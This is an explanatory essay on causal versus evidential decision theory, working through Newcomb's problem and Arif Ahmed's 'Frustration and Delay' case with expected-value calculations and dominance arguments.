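# Causal decision theory and stipulated correlations between choice and self-prediction

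## Causal decision theory, dominance and Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose the option she expects to do most to bring about what she wants. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), holds that she should choose the option she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. The two rarely disagree, since an act that causes something good is normally also a sign of it. They can disagree when an act is a sign of some earlier or hidden fact that it does nothing to cause. Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced philosophers to the best-known example, a puzzle he had learnt from the physicist William Newcomb.

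Newcomb's problem and many of its variants involve a predictor. The agent learns that her choice correlates strongly with something that already predicts it, so she may be able to foresee roughly how she will choose and how she will fare. Defenders of CDT think it gets Newcomb's problem right, but the variants are harder for them. In Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, for example, CDT recommends turning down what appears to be a free $1,000.

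### Options, credences and two kinds of expected value

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells treat an option as a proposition the agent can make true by choosing, and an outcome as a proposition that settles everything she cares about in the result. In the cases below, she cares only about money and values each dollar equally, so an outcome is the sum she ends up with, and its value is that number of dollars.

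A credence, written Cr, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent's conditional credence in a state S given an option O, written Cr(S | O), is how confident she is of S on the supposition that she takes O. It equals Cr(S and O) divided by Cr(O), so it is defined only when Cr(O) is above zero. This condition is usually a technicality, but it matters when she is still deciding whether to take O.

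The last piece is the dependency hypothesis, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the outcome depends causally on what the agent now does: if she took this option, such-and-such would result; if she took that one, something else would. Exactly one such hypothesis is true. She usually does not know which, and nothing she can now do has any influence over which it is. The causal utility of an option O is its value under each hypothesis H, weighted by her credence in H:

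U(O) = Σ Cr(H) × v(O, H)

Here v(O, H) is the value of taking O if H is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Under CDT she should choose an option with the highest U. EDT has a formula over the same hypotheses, which gives the option's news value:

V(O) = Σ Cr(H | O) × v(O, H)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the payoffs. The first uses her current credence in H, and the second uses the credence she would have in H if she learned that she had taken O.

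There are several versions of CDT, and for most purposes the differences between them don't matter. Robert Stalnaker proposed the first in 1972, in a note later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He weighted each result by the probability of a conditional, "if I did this, that would happen". This works as long as there is always a fact about what would have happened. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the problem that arises otherwise with a ticket that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would have landed, then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false. Each gets a credence of zero, so the bet scores zero and the theory permits buying the ticket. Lewis avoided this by letting a dependency hypothesis specify the chances of various results, so that an option can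 be valued as a lottery. Ahmed relies on this freedom because one of the options in his case leaves part of the outcome to a later choice.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, meaning that, conditional on her making either choice, her credence that he predicted it is 0.99.

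| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two columns can serve as the dependency hypotheses, since what is in the box fixes what each option would yield. The news values are then:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So EDT favours one box by a margin of $979,000. For causal utility, let q be her credence, as she stands there deliberating, that the million is in the box:

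U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

CDT favours both boxes by $1,000, and it does so for any value of q. The figure 0.99 never enters the comparison.

The predictor's accuracy does matter for EDT, but it can be much lower than the word "predictor" suggests. Lewis uses the relevant threshold in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: one-boxing is better news if the agent's credence in the million given one box exceeds her credence in it given two by more than 0.001. If the predictor is equally good at spotting both choices, any accuracy above 0.5005 is enough. At 60 per cent accuracy, the news value is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two.

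### The argument from dominance

Someone who rejects the formula for U will not be persuaded by a calculation that uses it. As Spencer and Wells point out, two-boxers therefore want an argument that doesn't mention expected value. The usual one appeals to dominance. One option dominates another if it does better in every state and the agent cannot influence which state obtains. The argument goes like this.

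1. The opaque box already contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent's choice has no influence over which.
2. The visible $1,000 is therefore free: taking it makes no difference to whether she also gets the million.
3. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000.
4. If the million is not there, taking both boxes yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing.
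5. So taking both boxes dominates taking one. She ends up exactly $1,000 richer in either state.
6. It is irrational to choose an option if another option dominates it.
7. So she should take both boxes.

The clause about influence matters, as Spencer and Wells show with an example. A moviegoer parks her car and meets an extortionist who will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She has excellent reason to believe him. In each of the two states, "windshield broken" and "windshield intact", she is $10 better off if she has not paid. But she should obviously pay, since a new windshield costs $1,000 and her payment determines which state she ends up in. Reasoning state by state is safe only when the choice does not affect which state obtains. Newcomb's problem meets that condition because the predictor fixed the contents of the boxes yesterday.

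Even some two-boxers reject step 6. Spencer and Wells themselves think it is false, and offer cases in which, in their judgement, a rational agent may take a dominated option. They defend two-boxing on other grounds. But rejecting step 6 is a problem for causal decision theorists, because anyone who rejects it must also deny that agents should always maximise causal utility. U averages over the dependency hypotheses using the same weights for both options, so an option that is better under every hypothesis also has the higher U.

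The rest of the debate keeps returning to step 2. As *Frustration and Delay* records, defenders of CDT often say that taking the $1,000 would never make any difference to whether one also got the million, that declining it amounts to giving up free money, and that everyone knew this in advance. "Free" here has a causal sense. But taking the $1,000 is very bad news about the million, since her credence in the million is 0.99 given that she leaves the $1,000 and 0.01 given that she takes it. An evidential decision theorist can therefore accept all of step 1 and still deny that the money is free in any sense that should guide her choice.

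One-boxers also point to the results. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand, and everyone knows this in advance. One-boxers therefore taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", from which Lewis took his title.

Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a million to take, because the predictor had set the riches aside for people who choose irrationally. A two-boxer who had taken one box would have gone home with nothing. Ahmed calls this reply the "opportunity defence". Lewis did not expect it to persuade anybody and called the result a standoff. Adam Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, likewise argues that the appeal to wealth does not settle which theory is right.

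### Causing a state and being evidence of it

Both sides accept the same facts about the boxes, but they disagree about how the agent should use a fact that her choice reveals without causing it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Her credence that the first toss will land heads is 3/4. If it does, her credence that the coin has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and her credence that the next toss will land heads rises to 5/6. The first toss is evidence about the coin, which influences both tosses, but it does not affect the second toss. Newcomb's problem can have the same structure if some earlier state of the agent inclines her towards one choice and also guides the predictor.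 The choice and the contents of the box are then correlated although neither causes the other.

Stalnaker gave the causalist's view of such cases when he wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to act. On his view, an agent who one-boxes changes the evidence while knowing that she isn't changing the facts it is evidence for. He accepted the odd-looking consequence that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet that she failed to get the million, although if she had taken one, she should have bet that she got it. He thought this gave her no cause for regret, since choosing otherwise could only have changed the fair odds on the bet. Gallow objects more generally, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, that EDT has agents choose an act for the good news it carries, even if another act would have left them better off.

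Real correlations often mix the two relations. Stalnaker imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who thinks two explanations of why smokers get cancer are equally likely. One is that smoking sometimes causes cancer. The other is that a genetic disposition to cancer tends to go with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Both explanations fit the statistics he has. In CDT, only the causal explanation gives him a reason not to smoke, because smoking would not change his risk of cancer if the genetic explanation were true. He can apply CDT without knowing which explanation is true, by weighting each by how likely he thinks it is.

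### What it is to stipulate a correlation

In a thought experiment, the author stipulates the correlation between choice and prediction and has the agent believe it. Nozick gave his predictor a track record. The predictor had often been right about the agent and about other people, many of them like her, and as far as she knew had never been wrong about her. Gallow, in his review *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, directly sets the agent's conditional credence at 60 per cent and supports it with thousands of earlier games in which the predictor did equally well with both kinds of player. In *Frustration and Delay*, an earlier brain state gives the agent a chance c, close to 1, of taking a particular box. An earlier version of the paper instead stipulates that at least 99 per cent of the people who choose a given box showed the matching brain state beforehand.

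The chance of a choice given a brain state can differ noticeably from the proportion of people making that choice who had that state. Suppose 1,000 people face Newcomb's problem after a brain scan. Of these, 900 have the state that precedes two-boxing, 100 have the state that precedes one-boxing, and each person has a 0.99 chance of choosing as their state indicates. On average, 99 of the 100 and 9 of the 900 will take one box, so only about 92 per cent of the 108 one-boxers had the one-boxing state. Neither theory's verdict changes at 92 per cent, but anyone who infers one figure from the other needs a further premise about how common the two states are or, for a single agent, how likely she thinks she is to be in each.

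The stipulation also leaves something out. It gives the agent credences about the prediction conditional on her choice, and leaves open how likely she is to make that choice. If a is her credence that she will take one box, an accuracy of 0.99 implies

q = 0.99a + 0.01(1 − a) = 0.01 + 0.98a

An agent who feels sure that she will take both boxes should therefore have a credence of 0.01 that the million is there, which makes the causal utilities 10,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. If she feels sure that she will take only one box, her credence should be 0.99, and the utilities are 990,000 and 991,000. Some philosophers doubt that an agent can have credences about her own choice while she is still deliberating. This doubt doesn't change what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever her credence in the million.

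Some stipulations describe a situation no agent could be in, even though each sentence sounds fine, as an example from Lewis shows. Suppose the predictor leaves the million exactly when he expects the agent to choose whichever option has the lower news value. If that option is one-boxing, then one-boxing brings almost certain news of a million, so it has the higher news value, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out two-boxing. If the two options tie, he leaves nothing in either case, so two-boxing has the higher news value by $1,000 and there is no tie.

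A milder worry is that the description is coherent but the agent has no reason to keep believing that the correlation applies to her. In the volume that Gallow reviews, José Luis Bermúdez argues that in realistic cases she could gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she acted. Her choice would then give her no further evidence about the prediction, so Cr(H | O) would equal Cr(H), and she should keep the $1,000 under EDT as well as CDT. Gallow observes that the causalist's position doesn't depend on this argument, since two-boxing is better whether or not anyone can predict her choice.

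That comfort depends on q dropping out of the comparison. It does not drop out when one option is to take some money now and choose a box in five minutes, because the value of that option depends on which box the agent expects to choose and where she expects the million to be. She then needs the correlation to value her options at all, while the argument that the money is free still relies on states she cannot influence. Can an agent believe such a correlation about her own choice and still reason by dominance?

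## The case in which causal decision theory declines $1,000

The case that raises this question comes from *Frustration and Delay*, a paper by Arif Ahmed, a Cambridge philosopher who has defended EDT in two books. The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, lists its abstract without a journal or year, among pieces from 2020 and 2021. Ahmed probably wrote the paper's two versions in 2019 or 2020. Both give page numbers for Armendt's *Causal decision theory and decision instability*, published in May 2019, and the later version cites Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*, published in 2021, as forthcoming.

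In the abstract of the earlier version, Ahmed calls the result absurd and says that it refutes CDT. In the later abstract, he says only that CDT declines a free $1,000, which leaves the agent $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way. He is also more careful about chances in the later version, which the discussion below follows except where noted.

### The boxes, the scan and the three options

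The agent sees two boxes, A and B. One holds $1,000,000 and the other is empty. There is also $1,000 in cash on offer. She has three options:

- A: take Box A now.
- B: take Box B now.
- X: take the $1,000, with no strings attached, and choose between the boxes in five minutes.

Five minutes ago the organisers scanned her brain to predict which box she would end up taking, whether now or later. The scan detects a short-lived electrical signature that always comes before decisions of this kind. The A-signature indicates a brain state that gives her a high chance, c, of ending up with Box A, and the B-signature indicates one that gives her the same chance of ending up with Box B. The organisers then put the million in the box she was likely to leave behind.

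Let H_A be the proposition that she had the A-signature, and H_B the proposition that she had the B-signature. H_A therefore puts the million in Box B, and H_B puts it in Box A. Her credence in H_A is p, which makes p her credence that the million is in Box B. (In one passage of the later version Ahmed describes p as her confidence that the million is in Box A. This is a slip, and a harmless one, since the case is symmetrical.)

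In the earlier version, the case is a twenty-sixth-century television game. At first the game has only the two boxes and is called *Frustration!* because nearly every contestant picks the empty one. Contestants become scarce, and an interplanetary treaty forbids the producers to pay people to appear on philosophical game shows, so they build the $1,000 into the game. They expect everyone to take it, but about a third of contestants decline. These turn out to be followers of CDT, and they almost always go home with nothing.

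### Three ways in which the $1,000 makes no difference

Ahmed takes care to rule out any hidden cost. The agent knows all of the following:

1. People with the A-signature take the $1,000 just as often as people with the B-signature. Taking it therefore tells her nothing about which signature she had: Cr(H_A | X) = Cr(H_A).
2. Among people with the A-signature, those who take the $1,000 have the same chance of ending up with Box A as those who turn it down. The same goes for the B-signature and Box B.
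3. The million is already in one of the boxes, and nobody can now move it.

Suppose that c is 0.99 and that 2,000 people play under these stipulations, 1,000 with each signature. Half of the people with each signature take the $1,000. Of the 1,000 people who take it, 990 get the empty box and leave with $1,000, while 10 beat the prediction and leave with $1,001,000. Of the 1,000 who turn it down, 990 leave with nothing and 10 leave with $1,000,000. Those who take the $1,000 win the million as often as those who decline it, so on average they leave with exactly $1,000 more.

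Ahmed thinks it obvious that the agent should take the money.

### What each option is worth under CDT

H_A and H_B can serve as the dependency hypotheses, since the agent can no longer influence which signature she had, and the signature settles what each option would bring her. Under each hypothesis the options yield the following:

| | H_A (million in Box B) | H_B (million in Box A) |
|---|---|---|
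| A | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| X | $1,000 with chance c; $1,001,000 with chance 1 − c | $1,000 with chance c; $1,001,000 with chance 1 − c |

Option X, in the bottom row, is the same lottery under both hypotheses. If she had the A-signature, Box A is empty and she has a chance c of ending up with it. Taking the $1,000 doesn't change that chance, so she probably gets the $1,000 and an empty box. If she had the B-signature, Box B is empty and she will probably end up with that one. Either way, she gets $1,000 and only a 1 − c chance of a million.

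Write K for $1,000 and M for $1,000,000. If she values a lottery at its average payout, as the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern has it when each dollar is worth the same to her, the causal utilities are:

U(A) = 0 × Cr(H_A) + M × Cr(H_B) = M × Cr(H_B) = M(1 − p)

U(B) = M × Cr(H_A) + 0 × Cr(H_B) = M × Cr(H_A) = Mp

U(X) = cK + (1 − c)(M + K) = K + M(1 − c)

Her beliefs about the signature affect the first two and drop out of the third. The chance c affects only the third.

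For CDT to permit X, its utility must be at least as high as that of A and at least as high as that of B. Twice U(X) must then be at least U(A) + U(B). But U(A) and U(B) always add up to M, because she is certain that the million is in one box or the other. So:

2K + 2M(1 − c) ≥ M

c ≤ 1/2 + K/M = 0.501

If c is above 0.501, taking one of the boxes now has a higher causal utility than X whatever she believes about her signature, though her beliefs determine which box that is.

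With c = 0.99, X is worth $1,000 + $10,000 = $11,000. If she has no idea where the million is, then p = 0.5 and each box is worth $500,000, so CDT permits her to take either box but not to take the cash first. If p = 0.7, Box A is worth $300,000 and Box B $700,000, so CDT requires her to take Box B at once.

These margins are so much larger than $1,000 that only a far larger payment could change the verdict. By the same inequality, when c is 0.99, X can be optimal only if the payment is at least $490,000. Anyone who finds it absurd to turn down $1,000 here will presumably find it more absurd to turn down $489,000.

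The threshold for c is highest, at 0.501, when p is exactly 0.5. The more confident she is about where the million is, the lower c must be for X to be optimal. At p = 0.7, c must be at most 0.301, so the signature would have to point to the box she is likely to leave. Refusing the $1,000 looks foolish because of the prediction, but at p = 0.7 CDT recommends refusing even when c is 0.5 and the scan has no predictive value.

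### What each option is worth under EDT

In the earlier version Ahmed adds that EDT always recommends taking the $1,000. The scan's accuracy in that version is the share of people taking a given box who had the matching signature. Suppose it is exactly 99 per cent for both boxes. If the agent learned that she was taking Box A now, her credence that the million was in it would be 0.01, and likewise for Box B. The news values are:

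V(A) = V(B) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

V(X) = 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

On this calculation, X is worth $1,000 more, which is also the difference between the two groups of players. The million adds the same amount to the value of each option, so only the $1,000 separates them.

The result is less secure when c is the chance of a choice given the signature, as it is in the later version, where Ahmed leaves the evidential calculation out. The news value of Box B now depends on p:

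V(B) = M × p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c]

Suppose again that there are 2,000 players, but that 1,400 have the A-signature and 600 have the B-signature, so p = 0.7. Half of each group turn down the cash. Of the 700 decliners with the A-signature, 693 take the empty Box A and 7 take Box B and win. Of the 300 with the B-signature, 297 take the empty Box B and 3 take Box A and win. So 7 of the 304 people who take Box B directly win (2.3 per cent), compared with 3 of the 696 who take Box A directly (0.4 per cent).

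| With c = 0.99 | U at p = 0.5 | U at p = 0.7 | V at p = 0.5 | V at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $300,000 | $10,000 | about $4,300 |
| B | $500,000 | $700,000 | $10,000 | about $23,000 |
| X | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

At p = 0.7, EDT also recommends declining the $1,000, because taking the less predictable box is slightly stronger evidence of getting the million. EDT recommends X only if p is between about 0.476 and 0.524. Even on the earlier definition of accuracy, EDT recommends X only if the scan is about equally accurate for both boxes, which "at least 99 per cent" does not guarantee.

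Even where EDT shares CDT's verdict, that verdict can still be wrong. But an evidential decision theorist can use the case against CDT without also counting it against EDT only if the case specifies that the agent is close to undecided about her signature, or that the two accuracies match.

### Ahmed's argument

Given the calculation, the argument against CDT is short. Ahmed states its central premise only in the last footnote of *Frustration and Delay*, where he compares his case with others. The steps are as follows.

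1. Taking the $1,000 makes no difference to the agent's signature, to the box she ends up with or to where the million is.
2. So the only effect of taking it is to make her $1,000 richer.
3. It is irrational to give up $1,000 when the only effect of taking it would be to make one that much richer.
4. So it is irrational to take Box A or Box B now, and she should choose X.
5. If c is above 0.501, CDT tells her to take Box A or Box B now, whatever her credences.
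6. So CDT tells her to do something irrational.

Step 1 restates the description of the case, and step 5 is the arithmetic above. Step 3 is the normative premise, which the argument needs to reach any conclusion about what she should do. It is very hard to deny when applied to an agent who cares only about money, and it is a weaker claim than the usual complaint that followers of CDT end up poor. Lewis's answer to that complaint, that two-boxers never had a million to take, does not apply to the 990 people who turned down the cash and opened an empty box, because each of them could have left with at least $1,000.

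Spencer argues against CDT from a different premise, the Guaranteed Principle. According to this principle, a rational agent who wants money will always prefer a decision that makes a larger sum available to one that forces a smaller sum on her. Ahmed does not need this principle. He also does not need Spencer's assumption that the agent knows she will follow CDT when the second choice arrives, because the inequality in step 5 refers only to the chance c, however that chance comes about.

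A defender of CDT has more room to resist at step 2. The stipulations compare people who take the $1,000 with people who turn it down, but the agent can turn it down only by choosing a specific box, A or B. Suppose she had the A-signature, so the million is in Box B. If she takes Box B now, she is certain to get the million. If she takes the $1,000 first, her chance of getting it is only 1 − c. Compared with taking Box B now, then, taking the $1,000 does affect which box she ends up with, at a large expected cost.

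The variant in which the scan predicts nothing supports this objection. Here c is 0.5, p is 0.7, and all three stipulations still hold. People who take the cash still win the million as often as people who don't, so by the reasoning of steps 1 and 2 the $1,000 is still free. But the agent is 70 per cent confident that the million is in Box B, and she believes that if she waits she is equally likely to take either box. Taking Box B now seems sensible, and EDT recommends it too. If that is right, the three stipulations do not by themselves establish that taking the money has no other effect worth caring about. Ahmed's case must depend on something else, presumably her knowledge that whichever box she takes, now or later, will almost certainly be empty.

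Ahmed can reply that she loses nothing she values by waiting. In five minutes she will face the same two boxes with the same beliefs about where the million is. If she is undecided now, she gives each box an even chance of holding it, and she will still do so after taking the cash. By taking a box at once, she gives up a $1,000 bonus, though she could have taken the same gamble later. A defender of CDT might object that if CDT ranks Box B higher now and will still do so in five minutes, it recommends taking the cash and then Box B. Ahmed answers that "the cash and then Box B" is not among her present options, because she cannot bind her later self.

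### Whether other versions of CDT escape

The calculation so far has used Lewis's version of CDT. In an early paper on the theory's foundations, Armendt counted four versions, developed by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms, Lewis, and Jordan Howard Sobel. He thought them very similar in spirit, but with philosophically important differences. Lewis suggested that they had more in common than first appears. Ahmed claims that his result holds for all four, for James Joyce's 1999 theory, and for any other version in which the problem can be stated.

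The result carries over because these theories share two features. On each theory, the value of taking either box now is $1 million times her credence that the million is in that box, so the two values add up to $1 million. They also treat the box she takes later as something for her to predict, which makes X worth little more than the cash. A theory must lack at least one of these features to avoid the conclusion.

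In the earlier version, Ahmed uses a formulation with conditionals, like Stalnaker's, and no chances. He divides the possibilities by where the million is and which box she ultimately takes, which gives four hypotheses instead of two. X is then worth $1,000 plus $1 million times her credence that she will end up with the full box. The scan's accuracy keeps that credence at or below 0.01, so X is worth at most $11,000, while one of the boxes is still worth at least $500,000. This calculation assumes that there is a fact about which box she would take if she waited. If there were no such fact, the conditionals would have the problem that Gallow's coin ticket illustrates, and the theory could not value X properly. Ahmed's proviso that one must be able to state the problem seems to cover this.

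Joyce's more recent theory also rules out taking the cash, though it looks like a better hope for the causalist. It directs the agent to maximise causal utility only after she has taken into account all the readily available information about what her acts may cause. That includes her own leanings, since a leaning towards Box A suggests that she had the A-signature and that Box A is empty. Taking them into account may change p, but one of the boxes beats X for every value of p, so her deliberation could never settle on taking the cash. Armendt defends a simpler rule, "unadorned" CDT, on which she should act on the causal utilities she assigns at the time, whether or not her beliefs have settled. The same inequality rules out X under this rule.

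This part of Ahmed's case is strong because the inequality holds however an agent arrives at her credences, and whichever of the several rules for revising them is correct.

### The comparison with the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem

Two-boxers describe the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem as free money. Ahmed ends by calling it ironic that everything they say about this free money also applies to the $1,000 that CDT declines here.

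The comparison is most effective against someone who two-boxes because the money is free. Such a person must either take the cash in Ahmed's case as well, and so give up CDT, or explain how that case differs. The comparison is less effective against someone who two-boxes on the basis of CDT. She can reply that taking both boxes has the higher causal utility in Newcomb's problem and that X does not have the higher causal utility in Ahmed's case, but she then needs another explanation of why causal utility is the right thing to maximise.

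One-boxers have a reply that two-boxers lack to the same charge of inconsistency. They decline the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and think the agent should take the $1,000 in Ahmed's case, but taking the money is evidence against getting the million only in Newcomb's problem. In Ahmed's case, with c = 0.99, the agent's credence that she will get the million is 0.01 whether or not she takes the cash.

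## Whether dominance reasoning supports taking the payment

To call the $1,000 free is to claim that the outcome in which the agent has it differs in no other way from the outcome in which she doesn't. In Newcomb's problem, there is only one way to decline the money, so it is obvious which outcomes to compare. In Ahmed's case, there are two ways to decline it, Box A and Box B, and one of them is worth a million dollars.

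An argument in the earlier version of *Frustration and Delay* skips over this difference. If a contestant is going to miss the million anyway, the cash makes her $1,000 better off. If she is one of the lucky few who will beat the prediction, the cash again makes her $1,000 better off. So she should take it. Set out as a table, the argument looks just like the one for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem:

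| | She ends up with the empty box | She ends up with the full box |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Even the figures are the same. Whether the argument works depends on whether these columns are states of the right kind.

### Two standards of independence

Dominance reasoning is sound only if the states are independent of the agent's options. Blackwell (2023) points out in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles* that philosophers disagree about which kind of independence is needed. EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that the agent's credence in a state is the same whichever option she supposes she takes. CDT requires only that her options do not causally influence the state.

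The table passes the evidential test if the agent is undecided about her signature. With c = 0.99 and p = 0.5, her credence that she ends up with the full box is 0.01 given each of A, B and X. An evidential decision theorist can therefore say that X dominates each box. At p = 0.7 the three credences differ, so this argument no longer applies.

The table fails the causal test at every value of p, because taking one of the boxes now would put the agent in the right-hand column and taking the other would put her in the left-hand one. She knows this, but she doesn't know which box has which effect.

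In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice. In Ahmed's case, the reverse is true of whether the agent wins the million. Two-boxers' remarks about free money fit Ahmed's case word for word, but a causal decision theorist who makes them is relying on causal independence, and the argument that the agent will miss or win the million anyway lacks that independence.

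### Ahmed's payoff table

Ahmed labels the four columns of his table by the box the contestant "ultimately" takes and by where the million is. Taken literally, these labels raise the same problem. Spencer and Wells require every state to be compatible with every option, but a contestant who takes Box B now cannot ultimately take Box A. Four of the eight cells in the rows for A and B would therefore describe something impossible. In each of the other four, she would get exactly $1,000 more by choosing X, which may be part of why the money looks free. But that comparison holds fixed which box she ultimately takes, which she can settle by taking one now.

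In a footnote Ahmed writes each hypothesis as a set of conditionals about what each option would yield. The columns then concern the box she *would* take if she delayed. Assuming there is a fact about this, taking a box now doesn't alter it. On this reading the table is:

| | H1: would take A later, million in A | H2: would take A later, million in B | H3: would take B later, million in A | H4: would take B later, million in B |
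|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| X | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

X yields $1,000 more than Box A in H1 and H2 and $1,001,000 more in H4, but $999,000 less in H3. Compared with Box B, X yields $1,001,000 more in H1 and $1,000 more in H3 and H4, but $999,000 less in H2. So X neither dominates nor is dominated by either box.

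Choosing X because it wins in more columns would be a mistake. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.99, the agent's credence is 0.495 in each of H2 and H3, where the prediction matches what she would do later, and only 0.005 in each of H1 and H4. The column in which Box A beats X is therefore about as likely as the other three together, and the amount at stake in it is far larger than $1,000. CDT declines the cash because of this difference in expected value. Dominance alone supports neither taking the cash nor declining it.

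### The row that the cash does dominate

The thought that the money is free is still partly right. Ahmed's table has no row for it, but we can add a fourth row, D, that resembles an option. In D, she declines the cash and takes now whichever box she would have taken later. For comparison, in row F she takes the full box now.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
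| D | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| F | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

X is worth exactly $1,000 more than D in every column, and the agent cannot influence which column is actual. If she could choose D, a causal decision theorist would therefore have to tell her to take the cash instead. With c = 0.99, the causal utility of D is $10,000 and that of X is $11,000.

But D is Box A in H1 and H2 and Box B in H3 and H4. It is whichever box she would take later, and she doesn't know which one that is. If someone told her it was Box A, she could see that Box A was worse than X, but she could also infer that the million was almost certainly in Box B, and she should take Box B. So the information that would let her identify the dominated row would also let her identify a box much better than the cash.

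In Spencer and Wells's case The Fire, a firefighter has worked out the causal utility of entering a building by each of three doors but has lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that one of the other two scored 0 and the other 10, but not which. She has no time to recalculate. Spencer and Wells say that she must use the middle door, even though she knows that another door scored higher. She is able to enter by the door that scored 10, but she can't use that description to decide where to go.

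The same restriction protects taking the cash from an obvious complaint. F beats X by $999,000 in H2 and H3, to which she gives a combined credence of 99 per cent, so anyone who takes the cash is almost certainly passing up the full box. A good reply is that she couldn't tell which box was full, but someone who relies on it cannot then object to A and B on the ground that one of them is D.

### Could-Have-Done-Better

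In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a blog post on one of Ahmed's books, Wolfgang Schwarz states a principle that includes this restriction. Under the principle, which he calls Could-Have-Done-Better, an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. He thinks it captures the simplest argument for two-boxing, and he defends it on the ground that an agent should do as well as she can in her situation.

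In Newcomb's problem, the principle rules out taking only one box. Before she decides, the agent knows that a specific alternative, taking both boxes, would leave her $1,000 better off. This remains true whatever she expects to choose.

In Ahmed's case, the principle doesn't rule out any option while the agent is undecided. She doesn't know that the cash would do better than Box A, because H3 may be true, or that it would do better than Box B, because H2 may be true. Nor does she know of either box that it would do better than the cash.

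The result is different if she may also use what she would know after settling on an option. If the prediction is perfect (c = 1) and she settles on Box A, she can infer that she had the A-signature, that Box A is empty and that she would have chosen it later as well. She then knows that the cash would have left her $1,000 better off. The same goes for Box B. If she settles on the cash, she learns nothing about her signature. So if she was unsure where the million was, the cash is the only option she can settle on without then being able to name a better one. For someone who accepts causal reasoning in Newcomb's problem, this is probably the best dominance-style argument for taking the payment.

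This argument has two weaknesses. First, it requires the agent to know that the cash would have done better, and when c is below 1 the stipulated chances don't provide that knowledge. With c = 0.99 and p = 0.5, an agent who settles on Box A can be at least 99 per cent confident that the cash would have done better, but high confidence isn't generally enough to justify a choice. People who insure their houses are highly confident that they would be better off without the policy, yet insurance can still be sensible because the unlikely loss is so large.

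The other weakness is that if she settles on Box A and learns that it is probably empty, she also learns that Box B is probably full. That is a reason to switch to Box B, not to the cash. In the original game, which has no cash option, settling on either box violates the principle on the same reading, although she has to take one. So a violation can't by itself show that a choice is irrational, unless every choice in that game is. A supporter of the argument could say that violations matter only when some other option avoids them, but this additional principle would need its own defence.

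Causal decision theorists have a related argument that seems to favour declining the payment. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, describes a friend who has looked inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Whatever she saw, she would advise taking both boxes, so the agent can follow her advice without hearing it. Similarly, a friend who had looked inside both of Ahmed's boxes would never recommend the cash. She would rank the full box first among the three options, because an agent who waits still has a 0.99 chance of ending up with the other box.

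The agent can't follow this advice without hearing it, though, because it might be "Box A" or "Box B". Knowing that an informed friend would never recommend an option is also not enough to rule it out. For example, someone who had found the firefighter's notes would never send her through the middle door, but she could still be right to take it.

### Whether "decline" is an option

So far we have compared X with A and B separately. Some of the appeal of taking the cash comes from treating the choice as one between X and "not X", and dominance does support taking the cash when the options are described that way. Whether the agent had the A-signature or the B-signature, declining gives her a chance c of the empty box and a chance 1 − c of the full one, and taking the cash gives her the same chances plus $1,000. With these coarse options, CDT therefore recommends taking the cash by a margin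 of exactly $1,000, whatever p is.

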